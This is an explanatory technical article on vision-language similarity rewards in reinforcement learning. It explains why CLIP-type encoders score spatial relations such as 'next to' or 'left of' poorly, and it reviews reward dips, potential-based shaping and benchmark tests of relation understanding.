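# Why vision-language reward models miss spatial relationships between objects, and what this shows about contrastive image-text encoders

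## How an image-text encoder turns a sentence into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot arm, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to score higher. Since about 2022, one way to supply the reward function has been to write the goal as a sentence ("a yellow block next to a red block"), take a camera image at every step, and use a measure of how well the image matches the sentence as the reward. A contrastive image-text encoder computes this measure. It is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures from the web to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the best known. Researchers have used such rewards to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, but the rewards work much less well when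 the goal concerns the relative positions of objects.

### From pixels and words to two vectors

In most current versions, the image encoder first cuts the picture into small squares, or patches. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's newer family of encoders, uses images 256 pixels wide and patches 16 pixels wide, which makes a grid of 256 patches. The network computes a vector for each patch, and its layers repeatedly mix information between patches, so each vector also depends on the patch's surroundings. These vectors, called patch features, still form a map of the picture, in which the top-left vector belongs to the top-left patch.

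Pooling then collapses the map into one vector, the embedding. The ten encoders compared in *Discarded or Unreachable* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) use several methods. CLIP's transformer versions carry an extra vector, the class token, through the network alongside the patches and keep only that vector at the end. SigLIP 2 uses a small attention layer that learns how much weight to give each patch, then adds up the weighted patches. One convolutional CLIP takes a plain average. Whatever the method, the embedding is no longer laid out like the image. If it still encodes that the dog is on the left, it does so as some pattern across hundreds of numbers.

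The text encoder does something similar with words. In CLIP, according to Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the caption's vector is the one that the network computes at an end-of-text marker, after all the words. A final projection brings image and text vectors to the same number of entries, so that one can compare them directly. The comparison is cosine similarity:

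$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The encoder scores an image against a caption by taking the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. If both vectors are scaled to length one, it equals their dot product.

### The contrastive loss, worked for two pictures

Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict each picture's caption word by word, and dropped the idea because it scaled badly. Matching is an easier task: given a batch of N pictures and their N captions, work out which belongs to which. They had 400 million pairs and used 32,768 at a time. Write $x_i$ for the length-one embedding of image i, $y_j$ for that of caption j, and t for a positive scale factor. The loss, which training pushes down, is

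$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i.

Take a batch of two, with made-up similarities and t = 10:

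| | "a dog on a sofa" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.20 | 0.25 |

For the dog photo, the right caption gets probability $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1})$ = 0.88. For the bicycle photo, it gets only $e^{2.5}/(e^{2}+e^{2.5})$ = 0.62, because the wrong caption's similarity is close to the right one's. Computed down the columns, the dog photo gets probability 0.73 for the dog caption, and the bicycle photo gets 0.82 for the bicycle caption. The negative logarithms of these four probabilities are 0.13, 0.47, 0.31 and 0.20, and their average, 0.28, is the loss. If all four similarities were equal, the loss would be log 2, or 0.69. Training changes both networks to raise the similarities of the matching pairs (0.30 and 0.25) and lower those of the mismatched pairs (0.10 and 0.20).

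In CLIP, the scale factor t is learned, starting at about 14 (one over a "temperature" of 0.07) and capped at 100. At t = 100, the same four similarities give a loss of about 0.002, so a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity is enough to bring the loss close to zero. Adding the same constant to every similarity in the batch doesn't change the loss. A native score of 0.25 therefore means little on its own, and no term in the loss favors a halfway score for a half-finished scene.

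The original SigLIP replaced this loss with a simpler one. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the N × N combinations as a separate yes-or-no question, match or no match, and add a learned offset that acts as a threshold. Both losses assume that a caption taken from one picture does not describe any other picture in the batch, which Zhai and colleagues admit is only roughly true. (Whether such batches ever force an encoder to register who stands where is a dispute for a later section.)

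### The similarity reward

At each step t of reinforcement learning the agent receives an observation and chooses an action by its policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions and is in practice another neural network. It then receives a reward $r_t$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of one received now.

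The similarity reward is the native score between the current camera image $o_t$ and the goal sentence g:

$$r_t=\cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(o_t),\,f_{\text{text}}(g)\big)$$

The system computes the goal embedding once, then runs the image encoder once per step. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) used this reward, as a plain dot product, for its base model. Some later systems, such as *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), add a weighted version of it to a sparse reward that is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The similarity reward is useful there because it is dense, meaning it gives the agent some feedback at every step, including the many steps before the agent first succeeds by luck.

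People wanted to specify rewards in sentences because hand-written rewards and goal photographs both have practical drawbacks. Writing a reward by hand is easy for some tasks and hard for others. The standard simulated humanoid comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of its center of mass, but nobody has an equally short formula for the lotus position. Hand-written rewards also tend to need the simulator's internal state, such as the exact coordinates of two blocks, which a camera in a real kitchen does not supply. A photograph of the goal avoids both problems, but it includes details that don't matter to the task. Mahmoudieh and colleagues describe a robot that should go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant. If the goal photograph shows a red chair and a yellow flower, the robot may turn away from a blue chair beside a red flower, even though that scene also satisfies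 the written instruction, which doesn't specify colors.

For body poses the method works surprisingly well. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid on eight one-sentence goals, and a human rater scored five of them, kneeling and the splits among them, at 100% success. Hands on hips reached 64%. Crossed arms and standing on one leg got 0%, although the researchers suspect that the humanoid's round feet may make the one-legged stance physically impossible. In a companion post, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, also describe the setup as a toy model for alignment schemes in which one pretrained model oversees another. The formula has lasted, too: Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, still start from it.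 (Their policies go on using the simulator's state, though. Only the reward does without it.)

### Contrastive encoders and generative models

The term "vision-language model" covers more than CLIP. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dual encoders, which embed the image and text separately and then compare the embeddings, from multimodal language models, which process image and text together and write an answer. Many of these generative vision-language models contain a CLIP- or SigLIP-type image encoder, but they usually pass its unpooled patch features into a language model along with a question. One can ask such a model whether the yellow block is next to the red one and turn the answer, or the probability of "yes", into a reward.

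Generative models are slower than CLIP, which is the main reason they aren't always used instead. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) timed CLIP at about 5 milliseconds per frame. Writing a caption with a small generative model and comparing it with the goal using a second model took about 2 seconds. Over a million training steps with one image each, CLIP would take about an hour and a half, and the captioning method would take about 23 days.

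### What a reward for placement has to do

A reward for putting one object next to another must be highest when the object is there. It should also rise along the way, since an agent that starts far from the goal has only the slope to go by. A reward is monotonic along a path if every frame closer to the goal scores higher than the frame before it. Here are three invented rewards for a block that approaches another in five frames:

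| Gap between blocks | 40 cm | 30 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Reward B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Reward C | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Only A is monotonic, but B and C fail in different ways. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the block can move one frame per step. Under B, leaving the block at 30 cm forever is worth 0.24/(1 − 0.99) = 24, while pushing it through the dip and staying at the goal is worth about 26.9. The best policy still reaches the goal, but it is hard to find. Under C, stopping at 10 cm is worth 27 and continuing to the goal is worth 25, so longer training only makes the agent better at stopping short. Mahmoudieh and colleagues saw a dip like C's with CLIP itself, in a case discussed in the next section.

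Even a milder flaw in the reward can make training fail. In MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car must climb a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but had a poor slope leading up to it. They could not train an agent on this reward until they gave the scene more realistic textures.

Zhang and colleagues measured monotonicity on six simulated robot episodes, using frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion. Their CLIP score rose in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive frames, but it rose at every step in only 2 of the 6 episodes. It ranked the last frame above the first in all six, but this is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because their score was the similarity reward minus a penalty for resembling the episode's first frame. That penalty is largest for the first frame itself, so any change in the scene, toward the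 goal or away from it, reduces the penalty. Object size also matters. In the peg-insertion task, the peg was about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input, small enough to fit inside a single patch.

### Left of, next to, in a row

"Placement" covers relations that need different tests. The rules that Mahmoudieh and colleagues used to label images from object coordinates show the main split. Object 1 is on the left of object 2 if its horizontal coordinate is smaller, and close to object 2 if the distance between them is below some threshold. Swapping the two objects reverses the result for "left of", a directed relation, but not for "close to", a proximity relation.

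Directed and proximity relations therefore need different tests. Swapping the objects in a true caption about a directed relation, such as "a dog left of a cat", gives a false caption with the same words, "a cat left of a dog". A score that ignores word order cannot separate the two. For a proximity relation, the swapped caption is also true, so the test has to vary the distance between the objects in the image instead.

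Published categories do not match this distinction neatly. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022), a dataset of captioned photographs, lists "near" under proximity, groups "beside" with "left of", and leaves "next to" unallocated. "Left" is also ambiguous, because a potted plant can stand to the left of a bench for the viewer but on the bench's own right-hand side. Liu and colleagues count a caption as true if it is true under either reading. In rewards that use a fixed camera, "left" normally means the viewer's left.

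CLIP can also do well when the goal is a shape that many objects form together, such as a row or a triangle. In *Dream2Real*, Kapelyukh, Ren and colleagues (2023) built a system that rendered a last pool ball in many positions, scored each image with CLIP, and chose the best. It completed a triangle of 12 balls in four trials out of five and an X of 9 balls in all five. Random legal placement completed the triangle in no trials and the X in one. The system again adjusted the raw cosine, dividing it by the image's similarity to a neutral caption that only listed the objects. Perhaps a finished triangle is visually distinctive, as a kneeling body is, so the encoder need not represent any relation between two particular balls.

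The same system helped less with proximity. When asked to put an apple beside a bowl, it succeeded in five of seven trials (71%), compared with four of seven (57%) for random legal placement. Because random placement succeeds more often than not, this task leaves little room to show what the encoder contributes.

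## What happens when the goal is to place one object next to another

The first clear case of the failure is a pair of plots that Mahmoudieh and colleagues published in 2022. They used CLIP's plain dot product to score two short series of simulator images. The first series showed a pendulum at various angles, and the goal text was "inverted pendulum". The score rose as the pendulum came closer to upright from either side, as a reward should. In the second series, a blue object moved toward a yellow one, and the goal was a yellow object close to a blue object. The score rose as the gap closed but dipped at the closest image, which fit the goal best.

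Mahmoudieh and colleagues also trained simulated robot arms on the CLIP score alone. One arm had to push a blue puck close to a yellow puck, another had to stack a yellow block on a red one, and a third had to place a yellow block to the right of a red one. The goal sentences were equally plain, such as "an image of a yellow block on top of a red block". All three agents failed. The same training algorithm succeeded with an oracle reward, which used the objects' true positions and gave a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, so the tasks were learnable. The CLIP score did work as a reward for balancing a double pendulum. An agent trained on it did slightly better than one trained on the simulator's own reward, a difference the researchers put down to chance. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell described the plain dot product as "Bad at spatial relationships" and "Good at discriminating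 Nouns" on the slides for their conference talk.

The dip could explain the failure on the pushing task, the only one of the three that matches the plotted sentence. Stacking and placing involve directed relations, so a different fault could be enough to make them fail. For example, if the score doesn't depend on which block is which, the arm gets no more reward for choosing the right side of the red block than the left. Mahmoudieh and colleagues don't describe where the failed agents left the objects, so we can't check whether the pushing agent stopped just short of the goal, as it would if the dip were the cause.

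### Other possible causes of the dip

The dip may have nothing to do with relations. When two objects nearly touch, one may hide part of the other, or the two may blur into a single two-colored lump at CLIP's resolution. If so, a caption that only lists the objects ("a yellow object and a blue object") should also score lower on the image where the dip occurs. Scoring that caption on the same series would be an easy control, but the published plot shows scores only for the goal sentence.

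Unrealistic rendering is another possible explanation, since CLIP learned from web pictures and simulated scenes can look flat and shiny. In Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments, a humanoid learned to kneel in 36% of trials with the simulator's original colors, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% when they also moved the camera. But the pendulum images came from a simulator too, and CLIP still scored them sensibly. Mahmoudieh and colleagues also computed heat maps of the image regions that drive CLIP's response to "red block" and "yellow block", and the maps highlighted the right blocks. So the rendering was good enough for CLIP to find the objects, at least in that scene.

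The dip could also be noise, since the score can shift a little when the arm moves or a shadow changes, and one short series cannot separate a systematic dip from a random one. Mahmoudieh and colleagues mention "many others" among their examples of spatial failure but give no counts. The three failed agents are stronger evidence than the plot, which is best taken as an illustration.

### Scores along correct trajectories

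Later groups scored whole robot trajectories, mostly in Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated arm tasks. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, took an expert's run on "press a button from the top" and plotted the similarity to that sentence against the gripper's distance from its goal. The similarity followed the approach in places and wandered in others. They call such rewards fuzzy, meaning that they get the coarse content of a scene right and the details wrong. Zhou and colleagues, whose system is called MARVL, found in 2026 that the score along a correct run of the same task often oscillated or fell even as the arm neared the button. (They built on Fu and colleagues' code, so the two plots are not really independent.)

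Zhou and colleagues also embedded images from five Meta-World tasks, each seen from three camera positions, and projected the embeddings onto a plane. The points grouped by camera position rather than by task, so a door and a drawer seen from the same side tended to lie closer together than two views of the same door. They infer that superficial visual features dominate the embedding, and that the reward therefore follows incidental changes in the image more than the robot's progress.

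The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel, so an image embedding is expected to change too. In most training runs the camera is fixed, so differences between viewpoints cannot explain why the score fluctuates in those runs. Still, the grouping suggests that changes relevant to the task account for a small share of the embedding's variation, so other changes can easily outweigh them.

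Another of their plots suggests that, in these renderings, CLIP may have trouble recognizing the objects as well as their placement. When they compared the five task instructions with images of the five tasks, the matching pairs scored only weakly above the mismatched ones, even though the tasks involve different objects, such as a door, a drawer and a window. Fu and colleagues likewise blame the bad rewards they saw on the gap between CLIP's training pictures and the simulator.

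In Zhang and colleagues' six robot episodes, the score rose reliably when the goal changed a large part of the picture, as when a cabinet drawer opened or a four-legged robot walked to a target. It changed much less for "The red cube is stacked on the green cube". Stacking is a relation between two objects, but the cubes are also small in the image, so either account could explain the smaller change.

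### What a dip does to the agent

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a block can move one step at a time toward its goal and that the encoder gives these scores:

| Steps from the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Value of resting there forever (γ = 0.99) | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 23 |

Resting in one position forever is worth 100 times that position's score, so resting one step short of the goal (26) is worth more than resting at the goal (23). Counting the rewards on the way, an agent that starts four steps out collects about 25.9 if it stops one step short and 23.0 if it goes all the way. Resting two steps short is also worth more than resting at the goal. Even if the block started in the correct place, the best policy under this reward would be to push it away.

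Rescaling does not help. Subtracting 0.20 from every score turns 26 and 23 into 6 and 3, and the order stays the same. In a long episode the best policy goes to whichever reachable image has the highest score and stays there, so a dip of 0.001 would have the same effect on the optimum as a dip of 0.03. (A real training algorithm might not notice the smaller one.)

The example assumes that the episode continues after success. If it ended there, the agent would lose all later rewards by finishing. Since the scores are all positive, even a perfectly monotonic score would teach it to delay finishing. Episode endings can also make a reward look better than it is. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the standard episode ends when the pole drops, so any positive reward teaches balancing. Rocamonde and colleagues removed that rule before testing CLIP, because otherwise the agent could have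 learned to balance the pole even if CLIP's score was uninformative.

### Two ways to soften the damage

The damage is smaller when the score supplements a task reward. Suppose the system pays 1 for every step at the goal, as the 2022 oracle did, and adds the score with weight ρ:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t^{\text{score}}$$

With ρ = 1, resting at the goal is now worth 123, and resting one step short is still worth 26. The goal remains the best place to rest as long as ρ stays below 1/(0.26 − 0.23), or about 33. But this depends on the agent receiving the task reward at every step. If it received a single reward of 1 on arrival, the goal would be worth about 24, and the agent would still do better to stop one step short.

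Even when the reward has the right optimum, the agent still has to find it. Before the agent's first success, the task reward is always zero, so only the score distinguishes one state from another, and it leads the agent to a point one step short of success. Fu and colleagues observed something like this in two Meta-World tasks. In the window task, the arm moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In the door task, it moved to where the gripper would be after opening the door, also without touching the handle, and got stuck there. They describe the training reward once as the score alone and once as the score plus the task reward, but this makes no difference for the door task because the agent never succeeded in training and so never received a task reward.

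A second method protects the optimum whatever the scores are. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can add rewards of a certain form to any task without changing which policies are best. One first chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how good the state is. For a move from state s to state s′ the agent then receives, on top of the task reward,

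$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole endless episode these extra rewards cancel almost completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

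With the made-up scores as the potential, the agent receives about 0.018 for each of the first three steps toward the goal. For the last step it receives 0.99 × 0.23 − 0.26, a penalty of about 0.032. Staying in place also brings a small penalty per step, 0.0026 at one step short of the goal and 0.0023 at the goal. An agent that starts one step short and stays there forever loses 0.26 in total. If it takes the last step and then stays at the goal, it loses 0.032 at once and 0.228 later, which is also 0.26. Only the task reward makes reaching the goal the better choice. The lower score at the goal can still slow learning, since it discourages the last step until the agent has discovered the task reward for reaching the goal.

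Bonuses for progress that don't have this form can reward the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides by Klassen (2016), describes a simulated bicycle that drove in circles to collect its shaping reward. If riding toward the goal is rewarded and riding away is not penalized, every lap adds reward. With a potential, the penalty for riding away would cancel the reward for riding toward the goal. The CLIP reward of Zhang and colleagues falls partly outside the guarantee. They call their score a potential, but they also add a bonus at every step that grows with the score, so the agent still has an incentive to seek states with falsely high scores.

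*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) relies on the guarantee to justify learning a potential from the error-prone judgments of a small generative vision-language model. The paper also points out that when episodes end, the guarantee holds only if the final state's potential is zero. In the block example, the encoder's score for the goal image would therefore not count if the episode ended at the goal. The last step would lower the reward by 0.26 whether or not the score dipped. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below 0.9 and give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that finishing is still rewarded overall.

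Both methods require a separate task reward. With a potential alone, all policies are equally good. The methods make a flawed similarity score fairly safe to use when success can already be detected, but they don't protect someone who wrote the goal as a sentence because no success detector existed.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

A dip involves two errors: the score is too high just before the goal and too low at the goal. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) call a reward for behavior that does not fulfill the instruction a false positive, and a missing reward for behavior that does a false negative. They argue that false positives do more harm.

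Researchers trained agents in three games with long tasks and rare rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key and leave a room. Some agents received one of two extra rewards for similarity to written instructions, computed by encoders that the researchers had fine-tuned on expert play. Others received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which did not use language. This novelty reward worked much better. In Minigrid, a grid world with navigation tasks, it led to a score of 55.5, against 12.4 and 19.4 for the two similarity rewards. Agents with no extra reward scored 24.9 there, and they also beat both similarity rewards in the other two games, though only slightly in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, agents also received similarity rewards for falling off cliffs.

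To separate the effects of missed rewards and false rewards, Huang and colleagues built a perfect reward for reaching each subgoal and then made two flawed versions of it. One version dropped a given percentage of the subgoal rewards. The other kept them all but added a small one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The agent's final score fell further with the second version.

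The two versions are hard to compare, however. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals, a 20% rate removes two rewards in one version and adds 200 false ones, each small, in the other. Huang and colleagues also say that their very sparse tasks may overstate the effect.

They also give a theoretical argument that treats the extra reward as an estimate of the best future reward obtainable from a state. A known result limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, provided the estimate is never too high. Estimates that are too low keep this limit in place, but a single overestimate can break its condition. This shows that false positives can remove a guarantee, but not that they always do more damage than false negatives.

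The asymmetry is also to be expected, because training pushes the agent toward high reward. The agent finds false positives and keeps returning to them, whereas a missed reward leaves it where it would have been without that reward. With a similarity reward, the distinction between false positives and missed rewards is relative, since the score is almost never exactly zero. The 0.26 in the example counts as a false positive only because the goal scores 0.23. It is especially harmful because the agent has to pass through that state to reach the goal.

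### Where the similarity reward works: body poses

Against these failures stands the humanoid of Rocamonde and colleagues, which learned most of its poses from the raw score alone. Every goal sentence began with "a humanoid robot":

| Pose | Rest of the goal sentence | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
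| Standing up | "standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |
| One leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0% |

For each pose, one of the researchers rated 100 episodes of the agent with the highest CLIP reward. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of its 100 steps. The sentences describing the poses were the first ones the researchers tried, and further changes to the wording and the training settings didn't improve results much on the last three poses.

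The humanoid's round feet cannot explain its trouble with crossing its arms or putting its hands on its hips. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP is the cause, because both poses look much like ordinary standing. The result for "arms raised" supports this explanation. That pose also depends on where the arms are relative to the rest of the body, but it changes the figure's outline, and the humanoid had a 100% success rate on it.

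None of these goals involves a second object, so the five successes provide little evidence about placing one thing next to another. The MountainCar prompt, "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", does mention a second object. With realistic textures, agents learned that task perfectly at most settings of a score variant that also used a neutral caption. But the flag is always at the peak and only the car moves, so an encoder that matched only "a car at the peak of the mountain" would do just as well.

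### Pool balls and fruit bowls

Dream2Real, the system with which Kapelyukh and colleagues completed shapes made of pool balls, is the best counterexample, because its goals do involve several objects. It also came with unusually useful controls. Besides placing the object at random, the researchers tried a caption that listed the objects without any relation ("an apple and a bowl"), and they tried the goal caption both with and without the neutral-caption correction. The table gives the success rates from seven runs per fruit or cookie task and five per pool task:

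| Task | Random legal placement | Objects-only caption, raw score | Goal caption, raw score | Goal caption, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in bowl | 0% | 0% | 29% | 100% |
| Orange in bowl | 14% | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| Banana in basket | 14% | 0% | 29% | 100% |
| Cookies in box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Apple beside bowl | 57% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Last ball of an X | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
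| Last ball of a triangle | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |

The third and fourth columns differ only in the caption, so comparing them shows the effect of the words about arrangement. These words raise the success rate from zero to four in five for the X and two in five for the triangle, and they help somewhat for most of the containers. Neither these words nor the correction helps with "beside", the only proximity relation in the table. A modest benefit could easily go unnoticed in seven runs, but the contrast with the shapes is striking.

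The 80% and 100% success rates came from the corrected score, not the native score that a similarity reward uses. Dream2Real also required less of the encoder than reinforcement learning does. It scored a fixed set of candidate images, smoothed the scores over neighboring positions to suppress isolated high values, and chose the candidate with the highest score. Only that highest score had to be in the right place. The scores didn't have to guide an agent toward the goal step by step, and no agent spent millions of steps searching for images that scored higher than they should.

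A triangle of twelve balls is probably easier than an apple beside a bowl partly because the whole arrangement has a name. People who caption a photograph of racked pool balls may well write "triangle", so CLIP can learn the word as a label for a certain look, as it does with "dog". Pool balls are often photographed in a triangle and rarely in an X, yet the X did even better, perhaps because the encoder transfers what it learned from other X shapes.

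A pair of neighboring objects has no such look. "A yellow block next to a red block" fits blocks side by side, one behind the other or at an angle, anywhere on the table. An image with the blocks slightly too far apart differs from a correct one by a few pixels. The placement of the triangle's last ball is also much easier to judge, because eleven balls are already in place and a single gap spoils the outline.

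The shapes also don't require the model to track which object goes where, since a triangle of balls is still a triangle if two of them change places. Containers hardly require it either, because there are almost no pictures of a bowl in an apple. A directed relation between two similar objects does require it, and Dream2Real failed there too. Kapelyukh and colleagues report that when asked for "a fork to the left of a knife", it often put the knife on the left.

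## How well the encoders tell spatial relations apart

When an agent fails to put one block next to another, the cause may be the encoder, the rendering, the camera angle or the training algorithm. Since 2022, researchers have therefore also tested encoders without an agent. In the usual test, the encoder scores one image against two captions that differ only in the spatial relation, and the researchers count how often the true caption gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

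### Four tests and their early results

The simplest of the early tests used computer-generated scenes of colored spheres, cubes and cylinders. *ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) used them to check whether CLIP could handle phrases that contain a spatial relation, before applying it to the task of finding the object a phrase describes. For each image, CLIP had to choose between a true caption, such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder", and the same caption with "right" in place of "left". Six versions of CLIP chose correctly in 43% to 53% of cases. In a control without relations, where a true caption such as "A blue sphere and a red cylinder" was paired with a false one such as "A blue sphere and a blue cylinder", the same six versions scored 90% to 96%. The scores were similar when CLIP had to match one caption to one of two images, at 49% to 52% with relations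 and 94% to 97% without.

So neither the artificial images nor the caption format was the obstacle. But the control is easy. In the example, the true caption mentions red, which is in the scene, and the false caption doesn't, so a score based only on which colors and shapes are present would pass.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, ran the test on photographs. They built part of their benchmark, ARO, from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs labelled with objects and their relations. They cropped each photograph to the smallest box around two related objects and swapped the objects in the true caption to make a false one. CLIP then had to choose between, for example, "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". It scored 49% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which have 7,741 cases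 each. The paper reports an average of 56% across all spatial relations, but this gives every relation equal weight, including "beneath", which has ten cases. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is about 50%.

Everyday photographs are a flawed test of spatial relations because mugs are usually on tables and rarely under them. To avoid this, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took their own photographs for *What's "up" with vision-language models?*. They photographed each pair of objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table, and changed as little else as possible. CLIP had to pick the right caption out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%. The smaller of two CLIP versions scored 31% and the larger 26%, while people scored 100%. The researchers then edited some of the pictures to make an object red, yellow, green or blue, and offered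 four captions that named different colors. Four CLIP-type encoders picked the right color every time.

Kamath and colleagues also built tests from existing photographs, some with captions about where a single object is in the picture (left or right, top or bottom). They found no consistent difference in the encoders' performance between one-object and two-object captions. Part of the difficulty may therefore be in identifying the position of even a single object.

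*Visual Spatial Reasoning*, a dataset by Liu and colleagues, is broader and messier. An annotator saw two photographs containing the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and chose a relation that held in only one of them. At least three other people then checked each caption. The dataset has 10,972 image-caption pairs covering 66 relations, with each caption labeled true or false. One of the false captions is "The cow is ahead of the person."

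CLIP scores how similar an image and a caption are, so it can't directly label a caption true or false. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote an opposite for each caption, such as "facing away from" for "facing" or "not ahead of" for "ahead of", and counted CLIP's answer as "true" if the original caption scored higher. CLIP was right about 55% of the time, while people were right 95% of the time. The word "not" may account for some of the gap, since people seldom caption a picture with what it doesn't show.

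Distances between caption embeddings suggest that part of the problem lies in the text encoder. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, measured these distances in CLIP's embedding space. The embeddings of "horse" and "tree" were well apart, but those of two captions that put the horse on opposite sides of the tree almost coincided. Any image must therefore get nearly the same score with both captions. A small difference could still be enough, because these tests only compare two scores, but the correct caption would have to get the higher one.

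### How a test can mislead

A model can also do well on such tests without using the image. For example, ARO includes the false caption "the grass is eating the horse", which is implausible whatever the image shows. Kamath and colleagues point out that GPT-1, a 2018 language model with no image input, scores 27 percentage points above chance on the spatial questions in VALSE, an older benchmark. The wording of the captions must therefore reveal many of the answers.

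In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a check for this. They keep the captions, the labels and the model as they are, but pair each item with a photograph that belongs to another item. Whatever accuracy remains above chance must come from the wording or from general expectations about the world. They subtract the remaining accuracy from the original one and call the difference the grounded gain:

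$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with the right image}-\text{accuracy with an unrelated image}$$

Their clearest example is a part of VALSE called actant swap. It has 949 pairs of captions, and the false caption in each pair exchanges who performs an action and who undergoes it. LLaVA-1.5, a generative vision-language model, picked the true caption in 93.26% of the pairs, judged by which caption it found more probable. With unrelated images it still picked the true caption in 88.51%. The right image improved its result by only 4.8 points, or about 45 of the 949 pairs. The contrastive encoders give a very different picture:

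| Actant swap | Right image | Unrelated image | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.26% | 88.51% | +4.8 |
| CLIP | 72.71% | 41.31% | +31.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 62.07% | 28.35% | +33.7 |

Given unrelated images, CLIP and SigLIP 2 scored the false caption higher than the true one more than half the time. Their raw accuracy therefore understates how much they use the image, while LLaVA-1.5's overstates it.

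The subtraction introduces its own bias, however, because a model that is already right 88.51% of the time can gain at most 11.5 points. LLaVA-1.5 achieved about 41% of its possible gain, SigLIP 2 about 47% and CLIP about 53%, so the models are much closer than their raw gains of 5, 34 and 31 points suggest. The check works better as a filter for test material. Li and colleagues used it to select five sets of items on which two generative models did little better than guessing when the images were unrelated. High accuracy on these "direction-balanced" sets has to come mostly from the image.

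Average accuracy can also mislead when an encoder prefers one caption whatever the image. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found cases in which an encoder was right on 99% of the photographs of one arrangement and 7% of those of the opposite arrangement. The encoder was giving nearly the same answer every time, though its 53% average could be mistaken for a faint ability to tell the two arrangements apart.

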